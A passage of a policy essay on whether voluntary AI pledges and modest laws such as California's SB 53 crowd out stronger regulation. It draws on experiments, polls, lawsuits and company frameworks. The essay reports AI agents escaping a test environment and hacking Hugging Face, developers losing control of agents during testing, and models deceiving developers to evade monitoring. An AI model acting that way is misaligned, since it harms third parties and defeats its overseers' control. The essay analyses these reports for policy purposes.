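Participants tended to rate the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the final experiment, 60% of people who considered the nudge first supported the tax. When the researchers also told people how little the nudge would achieve, and that most emissions came from other sources, support was 72%, about the same as among people who considered the tax first. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A legislator who wants a modest AI law without weakening support for a stronger one could therefore try saying plainly how much risk the modest law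 leaves.

Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked about as well, with 73% supporting the carbon tax. But the researchers did not try this message on people who had not yet considered the nudge, so it may just have made the tax more popular with everyone.

The researchers proposed that people embrace a cheap solution because it lets them avoid a painful one. If so, the nudge should reduce support more for a more painful tax, but in the one experiment that varied the description of the tax, it reduced support by about 8 points under either description. The role of cost matters for AI because voters would pay little, at least directly, for safety tests at a few large companies, whereas a halt would also deprive them of whatever benefits more capable systems might have brought. If people do embrace cheap solutions to avoid costs, modest AI rules should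 weaken support for a halt more than support for stricter testing.

In the earlier example, a rule that cuts risk by 10% does more good than harm as long as it leaves the chance of a stronger measure above about 19%, down from 30%. If that chance fell in proportion to support, the drop in the opening experiment would lower it to about 24%, and the rule would still do more good than harm. The largest drop in the table, from 45% to 26%, would lower it to 17%, and the rule would do more harm than good. In real politics, though, the chance doesn't fall in proportion to support. A policy whose support falls from 76% to 59% still has a majority, while one that falls from 55% to 45% loses its majority and may no longer have a chance of passing.

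### When companies act first

The nudge in these experiments was a gentle legal requirement. But the complaint about crowding out in AI has mostly concerned voluntary pledges, which other researchers have studied directly.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit the damage they do, affect support for regulation. They ran experiments on voters, on government officials, and on activists reached through Audubon, an American bird conservation group. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect on activists is striking because they have more reason than most people to distrust a company's promises.

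The effect depended heavily on how many companies took part. In a working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported it only when nearly every company in an industry joined. Their published article more cautiously describes the effect as strongest when all of them did. One company's pledge leaves an obvious gap for the law to fill, but a pledge from a whole industry can look like a solution. An agreement among the best-known American AI companies might look complete to American voters even if developers in other countries had not signed it.

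Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, doubted that the effect was large. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for companies' efforts in these areas.) They ran two experiments using real companies' pledges, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to be representative of the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

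One experiment tested whether Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste affected support for a bill under which shoppers would pay a deposit on plastic bottles and get it back when they returned them. Some participants read about the promises and others did not. Some also read that Coca-Cola supported the bill, or that it opposed it, as the company has done both in different places. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola but did not make the company more persuasive for or against the bill.

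For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions that should have made opinions easy to shift. The subject was neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Few people have firm views on them, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit these insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and everyone also saw arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose slightly, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale when Kim and colleagues compared different people and about 5 points when they compared the same people's answers.

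Two opposing effects may explain this small rise. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so were less supportive of regulation. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules. That belief was associated with more support, perhaps because a law seems easier to pass when big companies won't fight it. Kim and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so the results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

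They also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide pledge and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check showing they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a borderline statistically significant result. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues describe found that support rose moderately, mainly among conservatives, after individual companies made commitments.

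### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers asked people to compare. In the carbon tax experiments, participants could choose the mild policy, and many chose it instead of the tax. Kim and colleagues told people what Coca-Cola and Walmart were already doing. Voters who are offered an easy policy can feel that choosing it is enough, but news of a company's recycling programme doesn't give them anything to decide.

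The strict policies differed as well. A carbon tax raises almost everyone's bills, so people have a motive to believe that something cheaper will be enough. A ban on some insecticides costs the average shopper much less. People may also have heard so many corporate promises that one more changes nothing. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility and checked what participants already believed about companies' efforts.

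The studies differ in too many ways to show that weak laws crowd out strong ones while voluntary pledges do not. Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out from pledges, and no experiment here compared a pledge with a law with the same content. The two opposed beliefs in the Walmart study are a better guide to AI. A pledge is most likely to weaken demand for regulation if it convinces people that the problem is under control and the signatories keep fighting new laws. It is most likely to strengthen demand if the signatories say that their pledge is not enough and ask legislators to make it compulsory.

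All these experiments measured opinions within a single survey. People asked about a tax a minute after reading about a nudge might be more willing to support the tax after a year in which the nudge achieved little, so crowding out could be weaker in practice than in the experiments. It could also be stronger, because companies would spend that year telling legislators how well the modest measure was working.

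### A pledge can buy time

Companies may make promises to head off a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which activists can boycott a company, the company can regulate itself, and a government can impose rules. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but leads to delay. The company and the government are probably waiting for each other, since the government would rather not pay for inspectors if the company is about to restrain itself, and the company would rather not act before it has to.

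Who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a government is ready to act. If none is, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, so activists gain something they could not have got from the state. If a government is ready to act, companies regulate themselves to forestall its rules. The companies gain, and the activists would have been better off without the option of self-regulation. In an earlier version, Egorov and Harstad (2015) added that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, but makes public regulation more likely when there is one. For AI, this suggests that the same company pledge could be a gain in a country with no prospect of a law and a setback in a country about to pass one.

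In this model, a pledge can delay a law even if nobody is fooled. If companies really have removed some of the harm, a new law has less left to remove, and a sensible government might decide that it is no longer worth the expense. That decision is complacent only if officials overestimate how much harm the pledge has removed.

The more a pledge reduces risk, the longer it can delay a law before it does more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, that a pledge lowers it to 0.9%, and that a law would lower it to 0.5%. Without the pledge, legislators would pass the law in two years. The pledge lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points in each of those years, or 0.2 in all. But each year of delay after that adds 0.4 points, so the pledge does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than six months.

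A stronger pledge could delay the law for longer and still reduce total risk. If it lowered the yearly risk to 0.7%, it would reduce the total by 0.6 percentage points over the two years, and each extra year of waiting for the law would add back only 0.2 points. The delay would have to exceed three years to outweigh the benefit. If legislators were never going to pass the law, even the weaker pledge would reduce risk, because there would be no law to delay.

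### What polls can and cannot show about AI

The closest thing to a crowding-out experiment on AI concerns possible suffering in AI models rather than catastrophic risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its largest model had experiences of its own. Some participants learned that there were safeguards to make suffering in the model less likely, some learned that there were none, and the rest heard nothing about safeguards.

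Among the public, 60% of those told that there were no safeguards chose one of the two answers at one end of the scale from support to opposition, compared with 30% of those told that there were safeguards and 34% of those told nothing. Learning that safeguards were missing therefore changed answers much more than learning that they existed. People may assume that somebody has taken precautions unless they hear otherwise. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, a new pledge would add little complacency, because much of it already exists. But the scenario was about the welfare of AI systems and involved no law.

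*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. If companies' pledges increase trust, they could lower support for such measures. But the survey cannot show that trust causes the lower support, since people who dislike regulation may be more willing to trust companies. And the Coca-Cola experiment found that a company's promises can improve its image without changing people's views on a law.

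*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI in general. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

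Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. The preference for putting governments rather than companies in charge was only about a quarter as large. It disappeared for AI in the workplace, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Lundgren and Tallberg read their results as a call for public regulation, but the weak preference for governments is also consistent with crowding out, because people who care a lot about safety but little about who provides it might accept a convincing promise from the companies.

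American polls that ask about the choice directly find a much stronger preference for binding rules. *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates AI safety rules, found that voters preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, goals that few people would oppose.

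Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an earlier poll by the same think tank, which found that Americans would rather ban AI development than have no regulation at all. Together, the two polls suggest that a ban loses support when the alternative is mandatory standards rather than no regulation. But the 2026 poll made people choose one of two positions, so they could not ask for standards now and a ban later. This makes it weaker evidence of crowding out than the carbon tax experiments, where support fell even though people could have both policies.

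An inexpensive experiment would settle the question for public opinion. A pollster could describe a voluntary AI agreement to half of the participants, ask everyone whether they support a binding law, and compare the halves. By the usual rule of thumb, each half needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ² people, where *p* is the share who support the law and δ is the smallest drop the pollster wants to be fairly sure of detecting. If support is 65%, detecting a 15-point drop takes about 160 people in each half, and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,460. Verasight polled 1,690 American adults in June 2026 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), enough to detect a drop of about 7 points if it had split them this way.

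### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft, and report publicly on what the models could do. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16.

Public demand for regulation did not collapse after the announcement. Less than three weeks later, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% wanted a federal agency to regulate it, while 14% did not. Later polls asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend, but they also found large majorities for binding rules. For example, in AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, more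 than three-quarters preferred federal safety requirements to self-regulation. Support might have been higher without the commitments, but they clearly did not persuade most voters that the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves.

On 30 October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order followed the voluntary pledge by about three months, but the two were probably parts of one plan rather than a case of crowding in, because the White House had already said in July that it was working on an executive order. A binding rule can also be weak if it rests on one president's signature. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

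Congress passed no comparable law in the meantime, but the commitments may not be the reason. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, even though there was no similar agreement on privacy.

The companies' record on their promises gave critics a good argument for legislation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 52%, and the best company, OpenAI, reached 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have protected their weights without saying so, since a company has reasons not to describe its defences, but voters and legislators can't tell which ones did. If someone checks whether companies keep their promises, a broken or unverifiable promise can lead people to demand a law they would not have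 demanded if nobody had promised anything.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

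The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor could check whether a company is doing what it promised. But if nobody outside the company could read the audit, the accord would be more reassuring without making compliance easier to check.

The political setting is less favourable than it was in 2023 to crowding in, where modest safeguards increase the demand for stronger ones. Biden's White House presented its agreement with AI companies as a step towards binding rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and, in December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In Egorov and Harstad's terms, the government ready to act is now more likely to be a state legislature or a future Congress than the White House. Companies that want to forestall those legislators have a reason to point to the agreement, whatever their motives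 for signing it.

Malhotra and colleagues' findings also give some cause for concern. Six of the best-known American AI companies signed together, which is closer to the industry-wide pledge that had the largest effect in their experiments than to a promise from Walmart alone. But Americans were already suspicious of the companies. In Verasight's June poll, only 9% thought the companies' own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to protect the public.

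It is too early to tell whether the accord has weakened calls for binding law. Polls alone will not answer the question, because further incidents or new models could raise demand for legislation while the accord lowered it. Stronger evidence would be legislators who supported a binding bill before September citing the accord as a reason to drop it.

### From California to other states

The best real-world evidence for crowding in comes from the states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener had also introduced. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois took up the subject with SB 315.

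The passage of SB 53 after the veto is weak evidence for crowding in, because California had no modest law in place during that year that could have led to it. The episode is better evidence against refusing a weak measure in the hope of a stronger one, since Newsom vetoed a bill that he said did not cover enough, and California then got a law that demanded less.

New York is a more mixed case. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, so California's example cannot explain that vote. But it did influence the final act, which Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53 and lower the fines. A law in one state can make it easier for the next state to act, because companies already comply with similar rules and legislators can copy a text that has already passed despite criticism. The same text can also become the level that later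 laws are expected to match, which may keep all of them modest.

The attempts to override state laws count against crowding in, the idea that modest safeguards build demand for stronger ones. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Trump then pursued the same aim through the courts with an order in December 2025. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), federal proposals still differed in mid-2026 on whether states should keep their authority over AI, and overriding state laws was the least popular idea the poll tested.

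The people trying to override state laws think that there is too much regulation, or that 50 different sets of rules are worse than one. Their resistance differs from the complacency in the experiments because it does not come from feeling protected by the laws. But the result for *r* could be the same. If modest state laws provoked Congress into passing a weak federal law that overrode them, the states would lose the power to pass anything stronger. That has not happened so far, and the House acted before SB 53 existed, so it was responding to state regulation in general.

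The order of these events cannot prove that one law caused another. AI systems became more capable and better known throughout the period, which would have increased the pressure for legislation anyway. Looking only at the states that acted is also misleading, because a modest law elsewhere may have ended the discussion unnoticed. And a series of similar laws is evidence that modest regulation spreads, but not that it grows stricter.

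A fairer test would compare states that narrowly passed a modest AI law with states that narrowly rejected one, and count how many in each group later adopted something stricter. States on either side of a close vote should be alike in other ways, so the law would probably explain any lasting difference between them. There are still too few such laws, and most are too new, for this comparison.

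## What have AI safeguards made developers do?

A safeguard can reduce risk directly only if developers act differently because of it. They might publish information they would have withheld, or take more care in training, testing or releasing a model. The evidence is best on disclosure, because anyone can check what a company has published. It is harder to confirm that a company has changed its conduct. The evidence is weakest on the most important question, whether safeguards have reduced the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can observe such a reduction directly.

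### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto of SB 1047, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Any later training counts toward the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

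These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the company identifies capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also describe the company's protections, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. But SB 53 leaves the specifics to the company, which could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply as long as it published them and kept to them. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

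SB 53 adds to voluntary plans mainly by penalizing companies that break them. It also bans materially false statements about the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These rules partly answer the complaint that companies can ignore their promises, but they also give company lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for a named capability before release.

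When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The company may not retaliate against employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting dangers to the authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

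Legislators weakened several of these provisions before the bill passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, took the internal-use assessments out of public view, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about ten minutes' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent, and a company could commit several violations at once, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a product.

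### An attack that did not count as an incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

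The reason is that SB 53 defines four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. Two require a death or injury, caused either by stolen model weights or by a loss of control, and the third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An earlier version of the bill was broader, and according to the legislative analysis, later changes narrowed some categories to actual harm.

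Airlines became safer partly by studying events in which nobody died. A reporting rule that applies mostly after people have been hurt or killed gives up that advantage, which is a strange choice for a law meant to warn officials about dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, to definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but this requirement does not cover the definition of an incident.

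Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to address this gap by amending SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential data. OpenAI had earlier raised concerns about the bill. It may have changed its position because the attack had embarrassed it, or because it expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to influence them. In either case, the existing law gave everyone a specific text to amend, which is how defenders expect a modest law to lead to a stronger one.

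During SB 53's first year, the public can read developers' frameworks and release reports but can't find out how many incidents they have reported to the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services won't start publishing anonymised totals until 2027.

### California went to court under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its experiments and broke its own internal policies.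 Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their published safety frameworks or lying about them. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the state's two claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, which both rest on much older laws. The older laws have practical advantages. Under the nuisance claim, the state can argue that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet, without showing that anybody died. And while SB 53's remedy for a broken framework is a fine, Bonta is asking the court for injunctions, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and for any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

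The fines Bonta is seeking could be smaller than SB 53's. He wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The injunction therefore seems more likely than the fines to affect OpenAI's conduct.

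In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Four non-profits had separately sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX days earlier in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which also relied on the older law. Private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking SB 53's safety duties, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, although employees can sue over retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalties, and there is no public sign that he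 has done so.

Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public documents, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, this points to another weakness in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no express power to enter a laboratory or repeat a company's tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, but so far the law relies much more on trust than on checks.

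Ziosi and colleagues recognise that California will need better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. They defend SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, much like the "option" that Sunstein recommends buying against irreversible harm. (Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.) On this view, we should judge the law by what officials learn from it. That is a fair standard, but the law fell short of it in the first big test, because OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

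### Laws that have barely begun

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027, but developers have had to register since November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits, starting in 2028. California legislators dropped an audit requirement when they replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicts that audits could return under the state's next governor.

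The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines.

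| Law | Position in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Registration has begun; other duties start in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

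For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, enough to influence when it releases a model. No fines under any of these laws are publicly known. New York could hardly have issued one yet, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for only four months. It is too early to tell whether the absence of fines is because companies are complying, regulators are not looking, or cases take time.

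Governments can also delay binding rules before companies have to follow them, as the EU did with its AI Act. The act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

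Postponing the high-risk rules has little direct effect on catastrophic risk because the duties for general-purpose models remain in place. The postponement matters more because it shows that legislated duties can be delayed before they take effect. Legislators passed the high-risk rules in 2024 and could cite them for two years, although the rules did not yet require companies to do anything. Companies that prepared early spent money sooner than necessary, and those that waited benefited, so more companies may wait when the next deadline approaches. An assessment of AI safeguards therefore needs to consider whether a statute's duties have taken effect.

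### When a threshold changed what a company did

The clearest examples of changed conduct come from companies' own safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its responsible scaling policy required these protections for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers, programs that check for dangerous requests and block the answers, and made the model's weights harder to steal.

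This is good evidence that a framework can affect what a developer does. Anthropic had described the threshold and the type of protection before it had a model that might need them, and it acted before any known disaster. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so the company had a commercial reason to leave them out.

But Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 it wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The judgement may be right, but an outsider would need the test data to check it.

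On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework, for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

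OpenAI gave up potential revenue, since companies would pay for a model that finds weaknesses in software. It also acted on suspicion without waiting for proof, as a precautionary rule should require. But the pause came less than four weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had other strong reasons to be careful, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. The framework may have caused the pause, or it may only have given OpenAI terms to describe a decision it would have made anyway.

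The Critical rating also did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, which it began to roll out on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The threshold will have worked as it should if the restrictions hold, because the public will get the useful parts of the model without the most dangerous ones. But if users can get around the restrictions, the rating will have done little except make the release look careful.

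### A promise that gave way

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

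Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. Its rivals would carry on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do research on the best models. The argument is reasonable if rivals really are close behind and less careful. But those are the conditions under which the pledge would have mattered. A company that promises to pause only when it is far ahead gives up little, because it can stop for a while without losing its lead.

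The change gave Anthropic a much stronger version of the "white knight" exception that Campos had criticised in 2023. It also weakens the case for voluntary frameworks as a step towards an enforced pause, because the company that had done most to promote such pledges decided it could not keep one on its own.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it would not prevent a similar change to a framework it covers. The developer would only have to publish the weaker version and explain why it made the change. This kind of law can stop a company from secretly breaking a promise, but the company can still withdraw the promise openly.

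In August 2026, after security incidents of its own, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, even though its policy no longer contained the pledge. This weakens the claim that the pledge was essential, since a company may pause without one. But the pause came only after the incidents, which shows why critics want rules that take effect before an incident.

### What does OpenAI's framework guarantee?

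Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, analysed the April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework using a method from the study of objects and design for describing what an object lets people do. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it. The researchers sorted the framework's provisions by whether each one demanded, requested, encouraged, allowed, discouraged or refused an action by OpenAI's chief executive, its internal safety advisers or its board.

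Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI had prioritized testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They concluded that the framework requested tests for a small minority of the risks but did not require any. It also let the chief executive reject the safety advisers' recommendations or decide without them, although the board could reverse the decision.

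Many of the missing categories, such as unfair discrimination and lower-quality jobs, are serious but would not cause mass death, so counting them all makes the problem look larger than it is for catastrophic risk. A more worrying gap is that OpenAI planned systematic tests for weapons and cyberattacks but listed the danger of a model escaping human control only as a subject for research. The following year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

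The framework also covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A disaster that killed 100 people would be catastrophic under SB 53, which became law five months later, but would not meet OpenAI's definition.

The conclusion that the framework demands nothing follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a document, and no company document can physically stop a chief executive from ignoring it. By this standard, almost any voluntary policy would fail, including a strict one that the company always followed. The claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities is also debatable. OpenAI had removed the "medium" level because it had not affected the company's decisions, and removing it permits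 such releases but hardly encourages them.

One piece of their evidence was also out of date. They wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to lead the board committee that oversees safety decisions, citing a 2024 announcement. Altman had left the committee that September, when OpenAI reorganised it under another director. The board was therefore more independent than they suggested, though the framework still did not oblige it to intervene.

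Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single framework and left out the effects of regulation and competition. More importantly, studying what a framework permits cannot show how a company behaves. The Astra case suggests that OpenAI sometimes follows its framework even when it could have avoided it.

Their finding matters more now that SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their frameworks. If a framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, overruling them is not a breach. The same is true of any other exception written into a framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system, provided that OpenAI announced the change, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the rival.

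### What would the companies have done anyway?

These cases don't show how much the safeguards achieved, because there is no comparison with what the same companies would have done without them. SB 53 itself contains evidence that the companies it covers would have published a good deal in 2026 anyway. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

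A law like this reduces risk mainly by changing what companies do when they would otherwise have done less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers who would not have taken a precaution create 20% of the total risk, and that the precaution cuts the risk they create by a quarter. Requiring it of everyone then cuts the total risk by 5%, even if every company complies. In the break-even example at the start, lowering the direct cut in risk from 10% to 5% raises the lowest acceptable chance of a stronger measure from about 19% to 25%.

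Counting the companies that comply will exaggerate a law's benefit, because the count includes those that would have acted anyway. It is more useful to look at how the least careful developers responded. A company's first safety framework, if published because of SB 53, would be stronger evidence for the law than another long report from Anthropic or OpenAI.

There are too few developers just above and below the $500 million revenue line to compare them reliably, and a company about to cross the line may comply early. Comparing states would not work either, since a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. A before-and-after comparison could not easily separate the effect of a law from that of rapid growth in AI capabilities, which would have made companies more cautious about some dangers anyway.

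Companies' internal records would be more useful. If a developer planned to release a model in March, found a problem in a legally required test and released a safer version in June, the records should show the original date, the finding and the reason for the delay. An auditor could collect such cases without publishing trade secrets. The auditor could also count tests that never changed a decision, which would help separate useful requirements from paperwork.

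### From changed conduct to lower risk

Even when developers change their conduct, people may not be safer. Anthropic's classifiers reduce the risk from biological weapons only if they stop people who could not get the same help from another model. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are useful only if criminals cannot get around them or find an equally capable system elsewhere. A determined user blocked by one company can turn to a competitor, although the safeguard still helps if the competitor's model is worse or arrives months later. Those months could give software companies time to fix the weaknesses such a model would find.

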